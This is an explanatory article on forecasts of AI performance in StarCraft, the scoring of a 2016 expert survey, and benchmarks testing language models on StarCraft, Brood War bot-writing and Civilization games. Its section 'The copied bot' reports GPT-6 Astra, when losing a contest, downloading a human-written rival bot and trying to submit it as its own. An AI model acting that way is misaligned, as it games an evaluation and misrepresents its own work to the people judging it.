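For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21 percent) responded, most of whom worked at universities. They were experts on machine learning, but not necessarily on StarCraft or forecasting. Each respondent received only a few of the milestones, chosen at random, and 24 received StarCraft.

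AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the wording of the StarCraft question. An AI had to win at least half of its StarCraft II games against the best human players, and it would receive "a video of the screen" as its view of the game. The question also described the game's continuous play, huge action space, hidden enemies and long-term strategy. Respondents estimated when the task would be "feasible". A task was feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

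Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a task to reach a given probability of being achieved, and the other half how likely it was to be achieved within a given number of years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the answers of the two groups, each of 12 people, separately.

| Question about StarCraft | Lowest answer | Median | Highest answer |
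|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 55% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 85% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 40% | 97% | 100% |

The first group's median answers gave a 90 percent chance within ten years, but the second group's gave only 55 percent. With 12 people in each group, luck could explain some of this difference. The form of the question probably mattered too, because it affected the answers to all the survey's forecasting questions. To combine the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave an even chance of success within six years, or by mid-2022.

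The surveyed researchers also estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by 2061. The forecast chance of success at StarCraft therefore reached 50 percent before the chance of machines surpassing people at everything reached 10 percent.

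A machine that is better at every task should also be better at StarCraft, so some gap was inevitable. Being better and cheaper at everything is also a much higher standard than general intelligence. The forecasts for other tasks are therefore a useful comparison.

| Task | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds, a simple physics game | 3 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 |
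| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after less than 10 minutes of play | 12.4 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 43.4 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 45 |

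Researchers expected a program to beat StarCraft champions about six years before one could learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a human beginner. They thought it would take nearly three times as long for a program to learn Go from about as many games as a human plays as for one to master StarCraft. Most of them apparently expected programs to master StarCraft through enormous amounts of practice rather than by learning quickly.

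These figures are averages from different, partly overlapping groups, so they don't show what each individual thought. In a similar survey in 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between how early researchers expected milestones and how early they expected human-level AI. StarCraft wasn't one of the milestones, but the result suggests that researchers saw single achievements and human-level AI as largely separate questions.

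### Scoring the forecast

In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored the 2016 forecasts in a blog post. It counted a task as feasible only if a laboratory had publicly done it. Because the survey's definition of feasible gave laboratories up to a year to do a task, Rethink Priorities compared researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years with what had happened after six and a half.

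The post originally listed StarCraft as achieved. On 3 March, after a reader disagreed, the scorer changed this to not achieved. AlphaStar had won ten of its 11 games against the professionals TLO and MaNa, which would be enough if "the best human players" meant professionals in general. But the scorer decided it should mean the very best. AlphaStar had beaten Serral, the 2018 world champion, only when he was playing under heavy restrictions. According to the post, AlphaStar won two-thirds of those games, while the forum report put it at four out of five.

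On a literal reading, none of AlphaStar's matches meet the separate requirement of "a video of the screen", because the game gave it a list of units and their properties. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly wrote that it used video input, but they also noted that it hadn't beaten the very best players. A program that had only the video would need to recognize every unit in a crowded battle and do without the extra information that AlphaStar received directly.

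Another reader of the post thought either verdict was reasonable, arguing that a laboratory could train an image-recognition program to turn the picture into the data AlphaStar needed. The survey asked about feasibility, so the program didn't have to exist already. The reader also suggested that AlphaStar could have beaten the best players without a limit on its speed, and the survey doesn't mention one. Both suggestions are plausible, but DeepMind didn't test either against the world's best players. A post about another of the 2016 forecasts, *atari early*, also said that AI was close on StarCraft but had not exactly met the prediction.

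The table compares a loose reading, which accepts professional opponents and direct game data, with a strict one, which requires the very best opponents and allows only video as input. The forecasts are the ones Rethink Priorities used.

| | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft by February 2023 | Achieved in December 2018 | Not achieved |
| Time after the survey | 2.5 years | More than 6.5 years |
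| Error in the median forecast of 5 years | Too late by 2.5 years | Too early by at least 1.5 years |
| Milestones achieved, out of all 32 | 11 | 10 |
| Milestones achieved, out of the 7 with a forecast of 50–89% | 4 (57%) | 3 (43%) |
| Brier score for all 32 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On the loose reading, researchers were therefore too pessimistic about StarCraft, because AlphaStar succeeded soon after the two-year point, by which the median respondent had given AI a 10 percent chance of success. On the strict reading, they were too optimistic, because the date forecast for an even chance of success passed without a public success.

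The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The final score is the average error, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Rethink Priorities treated the StarCraft forecast as 50 percent, so the two possible errors are equal:

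(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

The new StarCraft verdict therefore couldn't change the overall score. The score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 that day only because the scorer also changed the verdict from not achieved to achieved on a task that required explaining a program's moves in a game. The forecast for that task counted as a 10 percent chance, so the change raised its error from 0.01 to 0.81 and added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

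The StarCraft verdict would have affected the overall score if the scorer had used the survey's combined median of six years instead of the first group's five. Six years falls just outside the five-and-a-half-year window, and the scorer rounded such forecasts down to 10 percent. With the other 31 tasks unchanged, the overall score would be 0.205 on the strict reading and 0.230 on the loose one. A one-year difference in a median based on a dozen people can therefore determine whether the verdict matters.

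The strict verdict also doesn't show that the task was infeasible. DeepMind declared its StarCraft II challenge complete in 2019, so the lack of a later win may mean only that the company had stopped trying. The scorer acknowledged that counting only public achievements has this problem in general.

There are similar disputes about other games. The scorer concluded that AI had advanced more slowly in game playing than researchers expected, and listed the Atari task as not achieved. But Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 surpassed the human benchmark, about five years before the original survey's date for an even chance. They also counted poker as achieved in July 2019, ahead of its median date. If they are right about those two games, and the loose reading of StarCraft is fair, researchers underestimated progress on all three.

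### What Ben Weber expected

When DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in 2016, Weber, who ran the first AIIDE contest for StarCraft bots, expected it to take several years to reach professional level. AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa about two years later, and in January 2019 Weber wrote, "But I was wrong." His prediction was too vague to measure how far off it was.

Weber had also assumed that a program would need forward modelling, or simulating how the game might continue before choosing a move. AlphaStar reached professional level without such a search, though its network may still have learned something like planning. Weber wrote that it was unclear whether AlphaStar planned explicitly.

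Weber predicted that more training could overcome the limitations of the December matches, such as the single map and race pairing. Within a year, AlphaStar's ladder results largely proved him right. He was less sure that it would cope with new maps, and the ladder games didn't test this because AlphaStar had trained on every map it played.

Weber also wrote that he considered StarCraft "a solved problem". This was fair if he meant reaching professional level, the goal he had set for bot programmers ten years earlier, but premature if he meant beating everyone.

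### Surveys after AlphaStar

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their survey in September and October 2019, after AlphaStar's matches against professionals were widely known. They reused 18 of the 2016 milestones but left out StarCraft.

The 2019 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same calculation to the 2016 answers, the date was 2058. The 2019 definition required machines to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. This is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as the 2016 definition required, so the change in definition by itself should have made the date earlier.

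Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 to forecast again using the original definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could compare, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, so this shift could be chance, but neither comparison suggests that AlphaStar had made researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the StarCraft question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept all 32 original tasks, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. The 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom considered each task. StarCraft was not among the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

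Someone who knew about AlphaStar could reasonably give a future date for StarCraft, because the question still required an AI to play from video and beat the best players. But some respondents may not have known what AI could already do. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post pointed out that the 2022 respondents had given future dates for at least one task that AI had clearly achieved, and the scorer agreed that the respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments.

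| Survey | StarCraft question | Even chance of machines surpassing people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Included | 2061 |
| 2019 | Left out | 2060, with an easier definition and a different calculation |
| 2022 | Included | 2060 |
| 2023 | Included | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included all of AlphaStar's matches. It then moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several other language models were released in the year before the 2023 survey. These are a much more likely cause than a StarCraft program from 2019, although comparing survey dates can't prove what changed researchers' minds.

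AlphaStar could have had an effect too small for the surveys to detect. In 2023, people who were asked when human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing put that date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. With differences that large, a shift of a year or two could easily go unnoticed.

Researchers also had little reason to change their forecasts much. They had given machines an even chance of mastering StarCraft by 2022, so a win over professionals in 2018 was only somewhat early. They had also expected machines to master StarCraft decades before surpassing people at everything, so they could accept AlphaStar's success without concluding that human-level AI was close.

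## General language models and StarCraft

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level after training only on StarCraft II. Since 2023, researchers have also tested general language models on StarCraft, either by having the model play the game or by having it write a bot that plays without the model's help. A model that is too slow to play well might still write a fast bot, so performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on the other.

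### Turning StarCraft II into words

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, the first environment for testing language models on full games of StarCraft II, and a method called chain of summarization. The method condenses each moment of the game into a short text, then combines several of these to show how the situation is changing. The model uses the result to choose a strategy, and scripts control the soldiers.

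In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), most of the models tested could beat the built-in opponent at level 5 of 10, called "Harder". Ma, Xu and colleagues report in *Adaptive Command* (2025) that models with extra training on the game played real-time matches about as well as people in the Gold league, just below Platinum. Some of this success is due to the scripts. Tencent's fully scripted TStarBot2 could already beat the built-in opponent at level 10 most of the time in 2018.

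Later interfaces let the model control more of the game. Li and colleagues gave the model every action available in PySC2, including orders to individual units. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) added games between two models and support for all three races. To keep the text manageable, its software groups units and lists them by how close they are. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to predict what the player would see shortly after an action, so the agent could revise a bad plan before carrying it out.

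*Orak* (2025), which tests models on many video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model works on its answer, so a model that needs 20 seconds per decision isn't penalized for being slow. Adding screenshots to the text input made GPT-4o do worse and didn't improve the results of the Gemini and Claude models.

### Brood War Bench

In 2026, the programmer Ben Swerdlow tested models on Brood War in real time. He had built a version of the game that people could play only by giving instructions to an AI agent. Friends who had hardly ever played StarCraft did surprisingly well. They told him they had simply asked their agent to attack, and it had built a small army and done so. *Brood War Bench* describes what happened when Swerdlow let the agents play each other without people.

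The models ran inside coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which let a model issue commands on a computer. Swerdlow entered several models more than once, with different settings for how much they reasoned before acting. There were 171 matches, the number needed for 19 entrants to play each other once. These were the top ten:

| Model and reasoning effort | Won, out of 18 | Win rate | APM | Cost per game |
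|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18 | 100% | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 89% | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 83% | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 78% | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 72% | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 67% | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 67% | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 61% | 8.0 | $3.23 |
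| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 50% | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra high | 9 | 50% | 15.8 | $2.10 |

Astra and Sol cost more per game at lower effort, probably because they acted more often and each action required another call to the model.

Astra won every game at its highest setting, but Swerdlow concluded that no model had played above beginner level. He thought a beginner using a cannon rush would have won all of these games. He didn't test this, since the models played only each other, but the games he describes make it easy to believe.

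The OpenAI models often sent a worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. This worked far better than it should have, because the other agent often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond to a single worker while doing nothing else. The same models were bad at keeping up production. They delayed new technology and sent one or two basic soldiers at a time into defended bases.

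Codex often split the work among several copies of the model, with one running the economy, one producing soldiers and one commanding them. The copies barely communicated, so the one commanding the soldiers sent each new soldier straight into battle while the others were planning a larger army.

Claude Fable more often built up an economy and climbed the technology tree. It won one game with Mutalisks, but in another it had fairly advanced buildings when Opus 5 overran its base. Grok 4.6 was the weakest of the models Swerdlow discusses. In one 43-minute game, it produced more than 11,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands and made no soldiers.

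### Slowness or weak strategy

All ten entrants in the table were slower than most people, who manage at least 30 APM. At 12.6 APM, a player gives an order about once every five seconds. Grok's 43-minute game is the clearest case of losing by being too slow, because giving more orders would have been better, almost regardless of what they were.

Tests on other games confirm that slow responses alone can make a capable model play badly. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the same tasks in six arcade-style games, such as Snake and Tetris, with the clock stopped and with it running. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, which picks from a list of options, took about half a second. Sol did better in five of the six games with the clock stopped. With the clock running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

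In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test on the battle game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra did better when it reasoned less. It completed 25 percent of its tasks at low effort, taking 7.5 seconds on average to answer, and 17 percent at high effort, taking 16.7 seconds.

Speed doesn't explain the ranking in Brood War Bench, though. Luna acted almost twice as often as Astra at its highest setting, yet won half as many games. Astra won more games at each higher setting, the opposite of what happened in League of Legends. Sol did slightly worse at its highest setting than at the other two. Each entrant played only 18 games, so some of these differences may be luck.

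Swerdlow's charts for the first 15 minutes of play also suggest that different models had different problems. Grok had about 540 unspent minerals and two soldiers, so it could have built a larger army but didn't order one. Astra had about 240 unspent minerals, 15 workers and eight soldiers. Its economy was too small to support much more, though this may be partly because it gave orders slowly in the opening.

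Sending soldiers into battle one at a time is a failure of planning. It takes more orders than waiting and attacking once, so a slow player has even more reason to avoid it. Swerdlow found that Codex became much better at timing its attacks and coordinating its copies when he helped direct it, even though his help presumably did little to make the model faster.

TextCraft, a StarCraft-like game, removes time pressure. Two players command workers and soldiers on a 32-by-32 grid under fog of war, and the game advances only after both have given their orders. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a 900-game tournament among 18 models, each of which played 100 games. Astra won 96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won four. The researchers also quizzed nine of the models, including these two, on positions from real games, and all nine got at least 96 percent right. Haiku could evidently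 read the map but still played badly. With no penalty for slowness, 14 of the 18 models did best at the highest reasoning effort tested.

Artiles and colleagues then tested whether advice could make up for weak strategy. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5. A stronger model studied Haiku's practice games against scripted bots and wrote it a short handbook, which recommended six to eight workers, an early barracks and an army built around one type of soldier. With this handbook, Haiku won 55 percent of its games against Sonnet. With a handbook that the stronger model wrote from the rules alone, it won none. Against Opus 5, which adapted to its opponent, Haiku lost every game even with the first handbook, and it couldn't respond effectively when the handbook's plan stopped working.

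Letting models talk to each other doesn't always fix poor coordination. In two-against-two games, a team of Astra and Fable with a chat channel won only six of 24 games against the same pair of models without one. The chatting pair often agreed to save for another base, and their armies fell behind while they saved. On one map they agreed to this in all eight games and lost all eight. When the researchers replayed three of those games and edited the messages so that the partner objected to the new base, the chatting pair won all three.

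TextCraft had no human players, so its results can't show whether Astra's strategy is good by human standards. Swerdlow didn't report any games with the clock stopped, so there is no way to measure how much slowness hurt the models in Brood War. It probably explains most of Grok's failure. The better models seem to have had problems with strategy as well as speed, so faster answers alone wouldn't have made them good players.

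### Writing a bot in an hour

A language model can do all its slow reasoning before the game starts by writing a bot, which then plays without waiting for the model. Kai McPheeters first tried this approach in LLM Skirmish (2026), in which models wrote code to play a strategy game and could revise it between rounds. McPheeters's second benchmark, StarSkirmish, uses Brood War.

Each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, the language most Brood War bots use. It starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the code of three simple demonstration bots, and two of the libraries that human programmers use, one for simulating battles and one for analysing maps. During the hour, the model can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on those games. The practice opponents come in five tiers, from the demonstration bots up to the strongest human-written ones. The model's entry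 is whatever is in its folder when time runs out.

All games are Protoss against Protoss on three maps. McPheeters published the first version on 26 September (*StarSkirmish Bench*, 2026) and the second on 15 October (*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, 2026).

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, with five bots each | 9, with five bots each |
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each company's own coding agent |
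| Reasoning effort | High | The highest available |
| Opponents | 9 human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots and the other models' bots | 10 human-written bots and 3 demonstration bots |
| Games against each opponent | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Based on Elo ratings | Share of games won |
| Leading models | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about equal | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol |

Version 0.1 first used the results of all games to give each bot an Elo rating. The chance of beating any opponent then follows from the difference between the ratings:

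P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A bot rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten games for every one it loses. McPheeters used the average rating of each model's five bots to calculate the model's average chance of beating the 12 human-written and demonstration bots. He then rescaled the results so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, scored 100.

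Version 0.2 replaced this scoring system with the percentage of games won, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Opus 5.5 fell from a tie for first place to a near-tie for third with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. McPheeters changed the harness, the reasoning effort, the scoring and some of the models at the same time, so any of these could explain the drop.

Those three models scored between 37 and 39. Three of the 13 opponents were demonstration bots, so a bot that won every game against those three and lost all its other games would score 23. A bot that scored 38 and won every game against the demonstration bots would have won about 19 percent of its games against the human-written bots.

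Most of the highest-scoring models played more practice games against strong opponents than the other models did. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started early in the hour, when their bots were still losing these games. This practice may improve a bot, or better models may be more likely to choose it. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Luck also mattered, since Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart.

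### The strongest human-written bots

In version 0.2, Astra won only 7 percent of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. No other model did better.

PurpleWave was the AIIDE runner-up in 2017. Bruce Nielsen, who also wrote Locutus, the 2018 CIG champion, released Stardust in 2020. In one of the yearly contests since then, Stardust won 1,291 of its 1,350 games, and BananaBrain came second, winning 80 percent of its games. Stardust uses the same map library that McPheeters gives the models and a modified version of the same battle simulator, so its advantage comes from what Nielsen built on top of them.

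Each model had one hour to write its bot, while the page for *Stardust* on the code-sharing site GitHub lists more than 2,100 saved changes to its code. The comparison therefore shows that a model's work in an hour is worse than an expert's over years, but not that models are worse than people at writing bots. McPheeters expects models to benefit from more time and plans longer versions. The benchmark is also easier than a real bot contest in one way, because it uses only three maps, all for two players.

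It also does not show how any of these bots would do against people. According to the same GitHub page, Stardust is "mostly optimized" for tournaments between programs. Laboratories have released newer models since October 2026, so Astra's 7 percent may not remain the best result for long.

### The copied bot

McPheeters also runs public StarSkirmish contests. One on 2 October 2026 matched GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Astra was doing badly. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that it downloaded Stardust and tried to enter it in place of its own bot. The French article *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher* adds that Astra's bot had been losing to the second-hardest tier of practice opponents. McPheeters removed the copied code and let Astra continue.

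Accounts of what happened next seem to conflict. A few hours later, McPheeters said the restored program could beat top competitors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post from that Sunday in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could "avoid going 0 — 1000", and a reply two hours later saying it could not. The two statements may refer to different opponents.

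Several headlines described Astra as frustrated, but the reports show only what it did. Many called its actions cheating. Kicevski points out that the task was to build a bot, not to import one, though the article doesn't quote a rule against downloading code. Stardust's licence does forbid entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the written consent of its author, Nielsen. He added this condition because barely altered copies of Locutus had flooded tournaments in 2018.

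The episode doesn't undermine the 7 percent result. In version 0.2 of the benchmark, McPheeters turned off the coding agents' web tools and gave them no other internet access, whereas Astra could evidently reach the internet in the contest. McPheeters's description of version 0.1 doesn't mention internet access, but on that version's scale an unnoticed copy of Stardust would have scored about 100, even though the model had written none of its strategy.

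## General language models playing Civilization

Language models lost at real-time StarCraft partly because they were slow. A turn of Civilization can last until the model has decided, so a model that plays it badly must have some other problem. One likely problem is the large number of decisions late in the game. Some researchers let the model make all of them. Others let it set the overall strategy while the game's scripted AI moves the units, so the result depends on the scripts as well as the model.

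### The first results on CivRealm

CivRealm, the Freeciv environment from 2024, offers ten types of mini-game as well as full games. The mini-games cover city development, battles, and diplomacy, such as trading technologies. A generator made 10,000 versions of each type, with different terrain, armies or technologies.

Qi and colleagues first tested a reinforcement-learning program with a network modelled on AlphaStar's. The program controlled everything, including individual units, and trained separately for each task. It succeeded about 90 percent of the time in a few of the city-development games, but did much worse when the reward came late.

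In the full game, the agent trained for more than 2 million steps and learned to raise its score by producing units. Founding more cities would have worked better, but producing settlers reduces a city's population, so the score drops before it rises. Stanford students had a similar problem with HUBERT in 2018, when they rewarded choices before the benefits had time to appear.

Qi and colleagues also built two players from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In the simpler one, BaseLang, a separate copy of the model controlled each unit. Each copy saw only the 5-by-5 block of squares around its unit, but it could consult the game manual and records of earlier play. No copy saw the whole civilization, and BaseLang expanded slowly. The other player, Mastaba, added an adviser that reviewed the whole civilization every turn and sent suggestions to the other copies. Those copies also received a rough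 summary of a wider area.

Each player completed 50 games, five on each of ten maps. Mastaba built a larger population and army than BaseLang and scored higher. But its higher score triggered Freeciv's pirate invasion sooner, and it failed to defend itself. BaseLang sometimes survived longer because it was too weak to trigger the invasion.

These experiments measured growth rather than wins against the built-in opponents, and no people took part. About a decade earlier, Branavan and colleagues' manual-reading program had beaten a built-in opponent in most of its full-length games. But it could simulate 500 possible futures before each turn, which BaseLang and Mastaba couldn't do.

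### A better harness for the same game

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to CivRealm in *SAGA* with a newer model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and a much more elaborate harness. Copies of the model still do all the low-level play. A central planner directs six types of controller, which handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and soldiers.

CivRealm gives positions as coordinates, and language models can't reliably calculate distances from them. SAGA's software does this arithmetic and describes in words the distance and direction of nearby cities and enemies. The planner starts each turn with a short summary and requests details as it needs them. It also writes a separate plan for each area of play, so an approaching army can change the military plan without stopping work on a granary. Every six turns, or sooner in an emergency, the model reviews its progress and sets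 new goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other planning methods, three of which came from StarCraft II research. They rebuilt all five to use the same model and controllers. Each method played ten games of up to 150 turns on one small map, against two built-in opponents as well as barbarians and pirates.

| Method | Originally for | Average score | Average number of buildings |
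|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Freeciv | 60.7 | 16.3 |
| Chain of summarization | StarCraft II | 47.8 | 7.5 |
| HIMA | StarCraft II | 43.7 | 3.2 |
| Optimus-2 | Minecraft | 41.5 | 1.9 |
| Mastaba | Freeciv | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| EpicStar | StarCraft II | 35.4 | 4.1 |

SAGA's lead in buildings is too large to plausibly be luck, but its lead in score over the next two methods could be, because scores varied widely from game to game. Jin and colleagues' measures didn't include comparisons with the built-in opponents' scores or with human players, so the table shows only how the six methods compare with each other.

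SAGA lost its lead when any of its main parts was removed. Without the ability to request details, its average score fell to 30.9, lower than any other method's. Removing the descriptions of distance and direction lowered the score to about 45, as did removing the six-turn reviews.

The harness may even have mattered more than the model. SAGA averaged 51.2 with GPT-4o mini, more than any other method achieved with Doubao, a stronger model. Some of that advantage came from the expert-written strategy advice in SAGA's instructions. Jin and colleagues say a language model can't reliably set goals or learn from past games without such advice.

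SAGA can also learn between games without any change to the model. After each game, the model writes a review of which decisions helped or hurt, then uses it to prepare advice for the next game. Over five games, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90. With the same kind of reviews, HIMA rose from 31 to 81 and chain of summarization from 35 to 80, though both scores swung widely between games. EpicStar fell from 23 to 17.

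SAGA also improved over series of games on four maps. Jin and colleagues conclude that its lessons transfer to new maps, but each series apparently stayed on one map. The result therefore shows that SAGA can learn on several maps, but not that lessons from one map help on another.

### Diplomacy in CivAgent

Researchers at the Chinese games company NetEase tested a language model mainly as a diplomat in Unciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Player*). In their CivAgent system, scripts move the units. Every five turns, the model can take up to three initiatives, such as proposing an alliance, seeking peace or asking another civilization to join a war. It can also choose a technology and decide whether production should favour the army or the economy.

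Four versions of CivAgent, all using GPT-3.5, played 50 matches against each other. The average score across the versions was about 25. The simplest version, which used a single prompt, scored 17.6, and the full version scored 39.2. The full version could run a copy of the game forward to compare the likely results of its choices, and learn from reviews of its earlier play. Other civilizations accepted 60 percent of the full version's alliance proposals and 32 percent of the simplest version's. Since the versions played only each other, the matches don't show whether any of them was better than Unciv's scripted AI.

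Wang and colleagues compared models with human experts in two smaller tests. In the first, a buyer and a seller negotiated a trade, each with a secret price limit. The score was the percentage of the gap between these limits that went to the buyer. If the seller would accept as little as 100 gold and the buyer would pay up to 200, a price of 130 would give the buyer 70 percent.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share |
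|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 43% |
| GPT-4 | Human expert | 41% |
| Human expert | GPT-4 | 71% |

The experts won more than half of the gap against all five models tested, both as buyers and as sellers.

In the second test, one player made false statements about the game, and the other judged whether they were true. GPT-4 fooled the experts 74 percent of the time, and they fooled it 47 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better at spotting lies, because all the statements were false, so a player who believed nothing would have had a perfect record. All the models in these tests are several generations old.

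### Civilization V: estimating who is ahead

The CivBench for Civilization V also leaves low-level play to scripts. It runs on software that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vox Deorum*, and on Vox Populi, a modification of the game that volunteer fans have been improving for more than a decade. Vox Populi has much better computer opponents than the original game.

Each turn, the model reads a report and chooses a kind of victory to pursue, a technology to research and social policies to adopt. It also sets 34 weights, such as how aggressive the army should be and how much to value gold. The scripted AI uses these weights when it moves units and decides what to build.

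Wins and losses alone would show little about how well the models play. Each game had eight players and took about 24 hours to run, but produced only one winner. A player who nearly won gets the same result as one whose cities fell early. An average player would win one game in eight, and reliably distinguishing that player from one who wins one in six would take several hundred games. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive model in the study, played only 28 games in each of its two setups.

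Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. They used 551 games, of which 307 included language models and the rest had only versions of the scripted AI. The network received 23 facts about each player, such as the number of cities, how far the player was behind in technology, and votes in the world congress. It gave each player a strength, u, and converted the strengths into probabilities that add up to 1:

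P(player i wins) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(u₈))

If seven players have a strength of 0 and the eighth has a strength of 1, the eighth has an estimated 28 percent chance of winning and the others have about 10 percent each. Training adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the players who went on to win.

Chen and colleagues then averaged each player's chances over the game, giving later turns more weight, and converted the results of all the games into Elo ratings. In 146 of the 551 games, the winner didn't have the highest average, for example after a surprise science victory. The researchers ranked these winners first in their games, but the overall top ten was the same without this correction.

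They checked the estimates in three ways:

- **Prediction.** On games left out of its training, the network had a Brier score of 0.079. Giving everyone a one-in-eight chance would score 0.109, and an estimate from the in-game score alone had 0.088. The in-game score was a poor guide unless the winner had won by conquest. The network's errors shrank as games approached their end.
- **Plausible reasons.** In a simpler version of the estimator, falling behind in technology or policies lowered a player's chances, as one would expect. But military facts had little effect on the network's estimates even in games won by conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the in-game score already reflects military strength, and that the facts from a single turn can't show how a war is developing.
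- **Agreement.** Seven different estimators produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.925. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since all seven learned from the same games and could share the same errors.

Each model played in two setups. In one, it read the full report itself. In the other, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarized cities, armies and events in short briefings. The table shows results for four of the seven models, with the scripted AI's rating set at 1500.

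| Model choosing the strategy | Full report | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 1491 |

No model was significantly better than the scripted AI in either setup, although four combinations of model and setup were about level with it. The harness also affected how the models ranked. Sonnet was ahead of Kimi and Qwen with the full report but behind both with briefings.

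As a low baseline, Chen and colleagues added a player that chose technologies and policies at random and kept all the weights neutral, while scripts still moved its units. Its rating of 1339 implies, on the usual Elo scale, that it would do better than the full scripted AI about 28 percent of the time. A player with competent unit control can evidently do fairly well in these games without a sensible strategy.

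The models also differed in style. Sonnet spent 65 to 78 percent of its time pursuing a science victory, even when another copy of Sonnet in the same game was pursuing one. Most models changed their target two to six times per game, usually when they were behind, compared with about 20 times for the scripted AI. Chen and colleagues left a comparison with human players to future work, so nobody knows how a rating of 1500 compares with a typical person's play.

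### Civilization VI: playing through 76 tools

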